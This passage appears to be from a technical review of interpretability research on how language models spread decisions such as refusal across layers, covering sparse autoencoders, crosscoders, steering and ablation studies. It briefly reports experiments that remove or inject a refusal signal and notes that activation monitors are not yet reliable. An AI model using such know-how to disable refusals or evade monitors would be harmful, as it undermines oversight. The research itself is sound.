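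Sparing layer 12 changed the results on 100 harmful test requests by no more than one percentage point. The researcher concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. However, layer 12's signal, applied across the model, shifted a score of the model's tendency to refuse further than each layer's own signal did. When the researcher added layer 12's signal to harmless requests, the model refused 99 out of 100.

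The conclusion about redundancy is stronger than the experiment supports. The residual stream carries forward whatever layer 12 writes, so even when layer 12 is spared, an intervention at layer 13 can remove its contribution. One would expect the same result whether many layers wrote their own copies of the signal or a few layers wrote it once and the stream preserved it. Measuring how much each layer adds, rather than how much has accumulated by that layer, would help distinguish these explanations.

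The evidence also comes from only one model, and the scoring relied on keywords. Before any intervention, the keywords flagged 15 of 100 replies to harmless requests as refusals, but a manual check found that none were.

### The same feature at different layers

An ordinary SAE is trained on only one layer, so it cannot show whether a feature stays active from one layer to the next. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on the residual stream at every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. They found that a feature was often active at just one layer for a given token, and that this layer changed between tokens. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and remain active above it.

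They measured this with the variance of the layers at which a feature is active. For example, if a feature is active only at layer 6 on one token and only at layer 18 on another, its variance is zero on each token but 36 when the two tokens are pooled with equal weight. Across eight models, the average variance within a single token was on the order of 1% to 10% of the variance for the same feature pooled over tokens. Nearly all of the spread therefore came from features being active at different layers on different tokens.

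Knowing which feature was active also helped fairly little in predicting the layer. The pooled variance for one feature was 54% to 88% of the variance over all features together, so feature identity accounted for the other 12% to 46%. If a "decline" feature behaved like this, it would not belong to any single layer.

A feature could also disappear at the next layer because the SAE kept only the 32 most active features at each position, and others outranked it. The direction that represents a concept may also drift from layer to layer, so that a different feature represents it. To test for this drift, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to translate every layer's activations into more similar coordinates. In the three small models they tested this way, features then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token and varied less between tokens, but the overall pattern remained.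 None of the eight models had more than about 3 billion parameters, and features tended to be active at more layers in the larger ones.

Another approach is the crosscoder, which reads several layers at once and describes them all with one set of features. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of each of four models. When they blanked out one layer at a time, they found that the average feature depended on only about two layers, even though the features' weights were spread almost evenly over all eight, which would usually suggest that each feature drew on all of them.

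They then changed the crosscoder's structure and hid random layers during training. Features for US states, or for words expressing negative emotion, now drew on about seven of the eight layers, while features for digits and closing brackets still depended on one. This is weaker evidence that concepts are spread over depth than it seems, because hiding layers penalises any feature that relies on just one. The result shows that the information was available at many layers, but the residual stream would carry it to later layers even if only one had written it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, draws the same distinction between a feature that persists and one that several layers form jointly.

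### A different layer for each token

*ScopeSAE* picks a layer for each token by attribution, scoring each layer by how much the model's confidence in the next token depends on that layer's state. It then trains one SAE on the selected states. The main experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers numbered from 0, with layers 3 to 11 as the candidates. GPT-4o sorted 100 of the resulting features into four types. The table shows where the selected states came from.

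| Type of feature | Shallow (layers 3–5) | Middle (6–8) | Deep (9–11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| A concept shared by different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| Context or discourse pattern | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Token-level or syntactic pattern | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |

Concepts hardly appear in the middle column, though most should come from there if middle layers held the meaning. Features of the same type could also come from opposite ends of the range of layers. A feature for "impose", "enforce" and similar words came from layer 3 on 41 of 42 tokens, while one for evaluative words such as "positive" and "adverse" came from layer 11 on all 49.

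The paper doesn't present this as a refutation of the usual account of layers, because that account concerns averages over many tokens. A middle layer could represent a concept clearly on most tokens even if the next word is more sensitive to another layer. This defence is fair, but it also means the table cannot confirm the usual account.

The evidence is also limited because the table's "deep" column stops about three-quarters of the way up the model, so it doesn't show whether the last four layers choose words. The shares may depend on very few features. GPT-4o placed only six of 100 sampled features in the context category when the authors checked it against human annotators. The selected layer also depends on the selection method. When the authors scored each layer by deleting its entire state, they selected layer 3 for every token, because deleting an early state ruins everything computed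 from it.

For 87% of the features, all the selected states came from one layer. This does not necessarily contradict Lawson and colleagues, because the two studies counted different things. The 87% figure covers only the tokens on which a feature was most active, with one selected layer per token, whereas Lawson and colleagues pooled every layer over ten million tokens. A feature could easily have a usual layer for the tokens that activate it most and appear in other layers on tokens that activate it less.

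### Early guesses and later revisions

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) more directly challenges the claim that token choice comes late. The study used the tuned lens to read the leading candidate for the next token at each layer of four models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the leading candidates, compared with about a third of the final predictions. A common word is a sensible default guess when little context is available yet. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these guesses.

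A lens trained to imitate the model's output might itself introduce a bias towards common tokens. To check, Gupta and colleagues trained a version in which the most common token had a thousandth of its usual influence on training. That token still dominated the lens's predictions at early layers.

The layer at which the model's final choice of token first ranked highest depended on the kind of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, this happened around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Both models have 32 layers, so even content words typically ranked highest less than two-thirds of the way up. The layer also depended on the token's position in the answer. When the answer to a factual question had three tokens, the first ranked highest only from about layer 27 in Pythia, the second from about layer 20 and the third from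 about layer 12. A stock refusal may work similarly, with its first word taking most of the layers to settle and later words taking fewer.

A word can lead in early layers before the choice is final. If a model predicts "the" by default, some of those predictions will match the final output by chance. Later layers change most early predictions and could have changed these too. The results therefore undermine the claim that the chosen word first appears in late layers, but they are compatible with the claim that late layers confirm or replace it.

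Multiple-choice questions showed a different order. The valid options, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the model's layers, and the model chose between them in the second half. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this without the lens by copying the model's state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice one. The model still answered with a letter when the state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a later layer.

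This reverses the order in the staged view, since the model determines which words are allowed before it determines the answer. However, on such a question the answer and its token are practically the same. A refusal can be worded in many ways, so the decision to refuse could still come before the choice of tokens.

### Averages and individual tokens

Defenders of the staged view can accept most of this. The four stages were always meant to have fuzzy boundaries, and a layer can specialise on average without doing the same job on every token.

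Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, stopped a GPT-style model from using attention to bring in context after a chosen layer. The later the cutoff, the less the predictions generally changed, which suggests that the model had gathered most of the context before the late layers. The pattern varied between tokens in the same prompt. The researchers warn that layer averages can hide this variation, but they extend the layer-by-layer approach instead of rejecting it.

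Refusal also looks more concentrated in studies of the model's weights. In transplantation experiments on two model families, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that refusal depended mostly on MLPs, with layers 8 to 11 repeatedly standing out. The paper notes that this shows where the relevant information is stored, but not how the model computes a refusal from it.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that the best layer for reading whether an answer was correct fell between 56% and 70% of the way up in five models. This range is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the shallowest setting searched was 60% of depth and one model's best layer was at that limit. The paper also lists Qwen-2.5-7B as having 32 layers when it has 28, so that model's best layer was closer to 79%.

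Averages may also differ between models. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads that combine information and heads that preserve it. In Qwen3 models, combining was concentrated in an interior stage, but in Llama-3.1-8B the two kinds of head alternated across the intermediate layers.

The reply works less well when an average mixes very different groups. If half of all tokens took the lead at layer 5 and half at layer 20, the mean would be 12.5, even though no token took the lead near that depth. Gupta and colleagues' results for determiners and content words are fairly close to this example. "Token choice comes late" therefore describes the first word of a name better than it describes "the".

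## The view that the pattern comes from the instruments

Supporters of the staged and distributed views disagree about how models work, but both groups largely trust the measurements. A third view is that researchers find decisions in the middle layers partly because they look there, with methods that tend to produce decision-like features. The late layers might yield just as many of these features if researchers searched them as thoroughly.

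### Which layers researchers chose

Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers studying the largest models have usually picked one layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o, using about 136 billion tokens. They wanted to know why a model trained to give bad advice in one area, such as car maintenance, becomes malicious in others.

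| Study | Model | Layer | Reason given for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Halfway | Likely to contain "interesting, abstract features" |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Five-sixths of the way up | Should have many features without being specialised for next-token prediction |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Three-quarters of the way up | Same as for GPT-4 |
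| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Halfway | None in the description of the SAE |

SAE work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 used a layer about two-thirds of the way up. All of these layers lie between 50% and 83% of depth. The band that Gurnee and colleagues call the workspace runs from about 38% to 92% in Claude models. If other models are similar, all of these SAEs were trained on layers inside that band, so they could not have been used to detect decisions in the last layers or to rule them out.

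The stated reasons for choosing these layers also rest on part of the staged view. Templeton and colleagues looked in the middle because they expected abstract features there, and they found them. Their two other reasons apply at any depth: the residual stream takes less compute to work with than MLP activations, and using it helps with features spread over several layers. Gao and colleagues avoided the final layers because they expected them to specialise in the next token. Both expectations were reasonable, but a successful search of some layers is not evidence about unsearched ones.

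The GPT-4 layer also makes it harder to read these studies as support for the middle layers in particular, because Gao and colleagues describe it as near the end of the network. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment and language, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. The best features did better than individual dimensions of the residual stream, so abstract information was still easy to find five-sixths of the way up. They did not run the same test on a middle layer of GPT-4, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

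### What one layer can show

The residual stream carries signals from earlier layers to later ones, so a feature for declining a request found at layer 24 of a 48-layer model may come from an earlier layer. An SAE at layer 40 might well find it too.

Steering at layer 24 has the same limitation. If adding the feature's direction there makes the model decline, the later layers respond to that direction. The experiment doesn't show that the model normally makes that decision at layer 24, or that adding the same direction at layer 36 wouldn't work.

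A fair comparison of layers needs SAEs at many layers, with the same number of features, the same sparsity and the same training data. Even then, SAEs may rebuild some layers' activations less accurately than others', and a feature that seems to be missing may be in the part that the SAE failed to rebuild. That part can greatly affect the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed by their largest SAE, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. By one common measure, the same SAE preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, but that measure uses the damage from zeroing the whole residual stream as its baseline, and zeroing is so destructive that even poor reconstructions score well.

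### What a sparse code keeps

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that an SAE gives a biased account of whatever layer it was trained on, because the sparsity penalty favours a stable cue over behaviour that varies from one instance to the next. If they are right, the choice of layer matters more than it would with an unbiased SAE.

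They model the activation on a piece of reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is a direction for a cue that recurs in such text, such as the word "wait". The vector g represents everything that differs between pieces of reasoning, including phrasing and how a problem is divided into steps. It is random, with an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. To isolate the effect of sparsity, the SAE starts with exactly the right set of directions, so it would rebuild h perfectly without a sparsity penalty.

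With the penalty, the best code shrinks the amount along each direction by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. For example, let a and b both be 5, with 100 directions for the varied part. The cue and the varied part then each have a squared length of about 25, but the varied part has a typical size of only 5/√100 = 0.5 in any one direction. If λ is 4, the threshold is 2. The cue is reduced to 3, while a direction in the varied part stays nonzero only when it exceeds four times its typical size, which happens about once in 16,000 cases.

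Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length recovered from the varied part falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. In this example, less than 0.01% of it remains. They prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K largest activities.

They apply the theorem to cue words, but it doesn't require the cue to be a word. If a model represents "decline" along one direction and the many possible wordings of a refusal along hundreds, a sparse code will tend to keep "decline" and lose much of the wording. The layer would then appear to hold a decision without the words, even if it held both. This version of the argument is more worrying for the division between deciding and wording than the version about cue words.

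The theorem describes an idealised SAE, and Ma and colleagues offer it as motivation for their experiments. A real SAE usually has many more features than the stream has dimensions, so it could learn a separate feature for a common combination of small signals. Still, there is evidence that sparsity affects what features look like. At one fixed layer of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues varied the number of features that could be active at once. As they raised this number, short patterns of tokens described the features less well. The features became better at classification tasks, until the SAE was hardly sparse.

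### Inserting cue words

Ma and colleagues then tested features that a common procedure would label as "reasoning" features. To find them, they ran models on 64-token passages from worked solutions with explicit reasoning and from ordinary web text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage, ranked the features by how much these activations differed between the two kinds of text, and took the top 100 as candidates.

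For each candidate, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text. A feature that represents reasoning should hardly respond to three stray words. They tried several methods, including adding the words at the start, scattering them, replacing existing words and inserting short phrases. They then classified each feature by its strongest response. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded.

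The table gives results for the three main models: two of Google's Gemma models and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Responded, maths problems | Responded, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 17 | 35% | 79% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 46% | 45% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 | 56% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 50% | 90% | 79% |
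| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 65% | 90% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27 | 79% | 89% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 59% | 77% | 59% |

These shares include small effects, and taking the strongest of several responses raises them. For large effects alone, where the inserted words raised the average activation by at least 0.8 standard deviations, the shares are 23% to 66%. Even so, a label such as "reasoning" would be misleading for many of the features.

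The choice of layer also matters. Researchers who studied only layer 22 of the larger Gemma model would get a much better impression of its features than those who studied only layer 17 or 27. In the smaller model, the three layers look almost alike on maths problems, and on general questions layer 27 depends least on cue words. This counts against the idea that features become steadily more tied to words above the middle, although layer 27 is still well short of the end of that model.

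### Counterexamples written by another model

Some candidates did not respond to the inserted words. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each combination, 248 in all, and gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the job of finding out what they really detected. Gemini saw the tokens and passages that activated a feature most and proposed a hypothesis. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- text with no reasoning that should activate the feature anyway, which counted if the activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on the original reasoning passages
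- paraphrases of those passages that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, which counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum

Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early after three successes of each kind. None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini classified 236 with high confidence as false leads. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "The problem asks".

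The paraphrases test how reliably a feature activates when relevant text appears. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring this than showing that strong activations almost always occurred on relevant text. A feature for "Let's break down" would do well on their easier check if most passages with that phrase contained reasoning, but it would do badly on the paraphrases because it would miss reasoning worded differently.

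The test is very strict, though. A writer that can see the activations and try ten times will find exceptions to most descriptions, and a feature with six exceptions could still track reasoning on most natural text. The models also read reasoning from a dataset instead of producing their own. A feature that helps cause a model to reconsider its own answer might not be active when the model reads about someone else reconsidering theirs. Also, 64 tokens is too short to show an argument that runs over several paragraphs.

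Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of contrast. Reasoning could be spread over many features or take a form that no single direction captures. Refusal may also be simpler than reasoning, and a single direction might represent it well. Their results make a feature's label and strongest examples poor evidence that a layer holds a decision, but they don't show that middle layers lack decisions.

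A small steering experiment adds little evidence. Adding the top three features at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B did not improve its accuracy on competition maths or graduate-level science questions. One feature cut the science score from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would score about 25% on these four-option questions, which suggests that steering had damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

### Averaging over a whole reply

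The clearest evidence that the instrument affects the findings comes from a comparison of two SAEs on the same layer. In *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, a preliminary report from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained both on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same chatbot conversations. One was an ordinary per-token SAE. The other took the average of the stream over all the tokens in a turn (one user message or one model reply).

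They wanted an alternative to per-token features because they found many of them "boring". These features describe syntax or the specific tokens that express a decision, but an auditor wants to know about the decision itself. If middle layers represented only decisions and later layers determined the words, an SAE trained on a middle layer should not produce so many of these features.

In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The strongest per-token features were about arithmetic, digits and number systems, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

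Averaging over a reply's tokens removes most of what belongs to particular words and keeps what persists through the reply, which is close to the definition of a behavioural decision. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens. A feature for the digit 9 that reaches 10 units at one token and is absent from the rest contributes 0.1 to the average, while a signal for "this answer is wrong" with 2 units at every token contributes 2. Averaging also removes the order of events. If a model complies for 50 tokens and then refuses, the average mixes the two and doesn't show when the change came.

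Der and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the two sets of features. When it had to pick out a turn from ten random ones using only the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token features, against 10% for guessing. When asked which set described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time.

The per-token features probably did better in the first test because they often contained words or phrases from the turn itself, which make random conversations easy to tell apart. Comparing replies that decline a request with replies that comply with the same request would more closely test the distinction between deciding and wording. The second test records a model's preference, so it does not show that the descriptions are correct.

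Even with these limits, the comparison makes it harder to infer a layer's role from its features. Features from the same middle layer seem to concern words in one SAE and the character of the whole reply in the other. Because both SAEs used that layer, the experiment cannot show whether averaging would bring out the same features at 90% of depth. It might, because averaging would suppress token-specific content there too.

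### Depth patterns without SAEs

Proponents of the staged view can reply that similar patterns appear in experiments that don't rely on SAEs or any other learned set of features. The layer deletions by Lad and colleagues, the measurements by Csordás, Manning and Potts, and the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey later improved, all point to differences with depth.

Some SAE evidence comes from more than one layer. Ma and colleagues measured how much of each feature's total activation came from its 30 most activating tokens, using SAEs at every layer of Gemma-3-4B. This share was lowest in the middle layers, and they saw similar trends in other models. They used this result to justify their own choice of layers. The measurement still depends on the quality of each SAE, but the choice of layer can't explain the result because the measurement covers every layer.

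This reply is convincing against the strongest form of the instrument view, in which the whole pattern is an artefact of SAEs. Middle layers do seem to differ from late ones. The reply gives weaker support to the claim that decisions are located in the middle layers. Deleting layers tests next-token prediction, and low concentration on particular tokens could reflect topic or style as easily as a decision.

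Replacing SAEs also doesn't remove the problem of choosing a layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translate activations into text without using SAE features. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, another rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. But they trained this pair at only one layer, two-thirds of the way up, in each of the three Claude models they evaluated. They first trained the describing copy on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text so far, and the style of those summaries persisted. This initial training probably makes the copy describe themes and intentions more readily than the next word, whatever layer it reads.

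Late layers may also look less meaningful than they are because the tools for reading them are poor. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes such a case in InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this mainly to flaws in the network's design, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, at least 99% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. InceptionV1 doesn't produce text, so the case is only a parallel, but it is a reason to be careful about calling a late layer's unclear features "just token machinery".

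### Where practice stands

The large interpretability teams now give less priority to complete inventories of features. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now favours work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

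A monitor can be useful even if it doesn't read the layer where a decision first forms, as long as the layer it reads still contains the information. The choice of layer matters more when researchers want to change the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a translation so that the planned rhyme "rabbit" became "mouse", turned the edit into a steering direction and added it at the layer they had trained on. This worked only about half the time. One explanation they suggest is that the plan has its greatest effect at a different layer.

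## Do late-layer features select tokens?

The second half of the claim, that late layers determine the next token, is easier to test than the first because it doesn't require grading whole replies. Researchers can list the tokens that a feature's direction points towards and check whether the model becomes more likely to output them.

"Selects the token" can still mean three different things. Take a feature for the word "hair":

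- Its direction may resemble the row of the unembedding that produces the score for "hair".
- Amplifying it may make the model more likely to write "hair".
- The model may need it, so that without the feature it would write something else.

A feature whose direction resembles a token doesn't necessarily promote that token. In an early layer, a direction that resembles "hair" may only record that the model has just read the word. Even a feature that does promote "hair" may not be needed for the model to choose it. If "hair" scores 3 points higher than the next-best token and the feature contributes 1 of those points, removing the feature makes "hair" less likely, but "hair" still leads by 2.

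The main evidence on each property comes from a different study. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares features with the model's token matrices. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) amplifies features, and *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes them.

### Features that read a word and features that write one

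Arad and colleagues apply the logit lens to a feature's direction and keep the top 20 tokens, here called L. They then take 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token in each that activates it most. The input score is the overlap between the two lists:

input score = (activating tokens that appear in L) / (all activating tokens)

The output score requires an intervention. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activity by ten times that of the most active feature at that point. Before and after, they find the token in L that ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

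P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

output score = P(amplified) − P(original)

Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a token ranked near the top, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly its gain in probability.

One of the study's input features, at layer 8, has variants of "primary" at the top of its token list. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. With a moderate push, the model continued "She saw" with a sentence about a teacher. With a stronger push, it repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature changed the output, but apparently by changing how the model represented the input.

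One output feature at layer 22 has variants of "hair" at the top of its token list. Its output score is 0.81, but its input score is 0, meaning that none of the tokens that activate it most are in that list. When steered with this feature at a well-chosen strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with messy hair, but at too high a strength it only repeated "hair".

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers). In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. From about two-thirds of the way up, the pattern reversed. This supports the claim that late-layer features select tokens fairly directly, although the change begins well below where Gurnee and colleagues place the motor layers in Claude.

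Features between these two ranges scored low on both measures. This could be because they represent something other than single words, such as a decision, or because the logit lens produced the wrong list of tokens for them. Both scores depend on L, so a word missing from a feature's list does not raise its scores, even if the feature strongly promotes that word. This happened with "school" for the "primary" feature.

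A few features scored high on both. One at layer 18 of the 2B model has "contact" as its top token, but amplifying it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. "Lenses" is lower on the feature's list of top tokens, so this counts as a success under the output score, even though the feature seems to work much like the "primary" feature.

### What the scores did for steering

If output features really make the model produce particular words, they should also work better for steering. Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts for each feature and counted how many tokens from L appeared. Across all features, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

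Depth explains only part of this gain. Using all the sampled features from the later layers (16 to 25 in the smaller model and 24 to 41 in the larger) gave an average of about 0.8. Selecting among those features by output score raised the average to the same 1.1 to 1.4. Many late features are therefore poor at producing their own tokens, so a feature's layer does not reliably indicate what it does.

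The count is somewhat circular, since the output score already measures whether a feature promotes tokens in L. A fairer test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered replies on whether they express the concept, are fluent and follow instructions, with a combined score from 0 to 2. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 (86%) at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 (21%) at layer 31. The paper's headline improvement of two to three times is relative to the lower scores that AxBench originally reported for SAEs, not to the paper's own unfiltered runs.

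Each concept in the benchmark comes with one feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. The filtered averages may therefore cover easier concepts. With that caveat, the selected features at layer 20, about halfway through the model, steered better than those at layer 31. Output features are more common in late layers, but those in middle layers can steer at least as well.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, proposed a criterion that doesn't use a list of tokens at all. They amplify a feature and measure how much the top of the next-token distribution changes:

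C = −(1/k) × (sum of log p over the k most likely tokens)

ΔC = C(amplified) − C(original)

They call this the change in token confidence, and prefer features with a large change in either direction. They treat a lower C as greater confidence, which isn't always right when k is more than 1. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a C of about 3.1, while the much less certain 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give about 1.1. The selection ignores the sign of the change, so it still works as a measure of how much a feature disturbs the prediction.

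One study trained 90 SAEs on three models and reported that steering improved by an average of 52.52% over selecting features by output score, but the scores it lists for each model imply a smaller improvement.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence | Gain over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
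| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

The larger figure may come from averaging the gains of individual SAEs. The procedure also tested several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which could inflate the result.

All 90 SAEs were trained on a single middle layer of their model, so the study can't show how the criterion behaves with depth. It does suggest that useful middle-layer features are easier to find by measuring how much they change the next-token prediction than by checking whether they promote their own logit-lens tokens. Across SAEs, how well a judge could describe features from the text that activates them correlated only weakly with how well the features worked for steering (a rank correlation of about 0.30).

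### Reading a feature's role from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* avoids prompts almost entirely. The paper compares a feature's encoder pattern eᵢ with the embedding table E, and its direction dᵢ with the unembedding W:

input side = E eᵢ

output side = W norm(dᵢ)

Each line gives one score per token. The output side is the logit lens again, where norm is the model's final rescaling. The input side estimates which tokens activate the feature.

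A feature counts as "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores of its top 100 tokens have low entropy, meaning they are concentrated on a few tokens. The paper sets the threshold for each of these three tests at the median for one calibration layer and applies it to every layer of the model. For the output side, that layer is about two-thirds of the way up.

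| Comparison | Model | Calibration layer | Spelling similarity, at least | Embedding similarity, at least | Entropy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output side | Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
| Output side | Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 |
| Output side | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 |
| Input side | Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.149 | 0.282 | 4.6048 |
| Input side | Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0.153 | 0.348 | 4.6050 |
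| Input side | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.144 | 0.028 | 4.5976 |

The thresholds are relative to each model, so the share of features that pass is weak evidence of which model has more of them. The input-side entropy limits are also very loose. The maximum entropy for 100 tokens is 4.6052, so almost evenly spread scores can pass.

Alignment with the unembedding rises steadily only in Llama, where more than half of the features in the last layer pass on the output side. On Llama's input side, the share of features that pass starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. Both Gemma models have more semantic features near the start and end than in the middle, on both the input and output sides.

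The likely reason is that Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, while Llama uses separate ones. An early Gemma feature that activates on "primary" can therefore look like one that promotes it. The output scores help separate these cases. Early Gemma features often point towards the tokens that activate them, but amplifying these features seldom makes the model write those tokens, so in early Gemma layers a feature's resemblance to a token's unembedding vector is poor evidence that it promotes that token.

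The depth pattern is fairly robust. Moving the thresholds from the 25th to the 75th percentile cut the average share on Llama's output side from 33.4% to 6.9%, but barely changed the ranking of its layers. A larger Llama model, shown only the lists of top tokens, also mostly agreed on which lists were coherent. This confirms that the lists make sense, but not that the features have the predicted effects.

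The paper removed up to 100 semantic features at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, it took the text that activated the feature most, cut the text off at the point of strongest activity, and measured how the removal changed the score of the feature's top token. For comparison, it removed a non-semantic feature that was active at the same point and had a direction of similar length.

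The semantic feature changed the token's score more than the comparison feature did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. In Gemma, the semantic feature's median change was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. In Llama, it rose from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30. The comparison features changed the same token's score by about 0.1 or less.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between the semantic features and the others. Removing a feature subtracts its direction multiplied by its activity, but the paper matched only the lengths of the directions. The semantic features were at their peak activity, while the others only had to be active. The effect also grows towards the end partly because subtracting a direction that resembles a token's unembedding lowers that token's score almost automatically when few layers remain. The paper reports the size of each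 change without its sign, so the early Gemma results don't show that removal made the token less likely.

These ablations remove a feature's output, so they test only the effects of that output. They can't confirm what activates the feature, and the results about what activates features come from the weights alone.

### Removing single-token features

Cho and colleagues studied the simplest features they could define, those that respond to one word and its variants. They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text. They then compared the resulting change in the model's score for that word with the change from removing other features of similar activity.

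The experiment covered all 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE family. The three families (GemmaScope, LlamaScope and a community-made set called BatchTopK) differ in their training and in how they limit the number of active features. In 178 layers, removing single-token features lowered the word's score significantly more than removing the other features did.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Layers whose features disrupted later layers | Recovery | Median change in score |
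|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% | −0.002 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% | −0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% | −0.006 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% | −0.027 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% | −0.374 |
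| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% | −0.003 |

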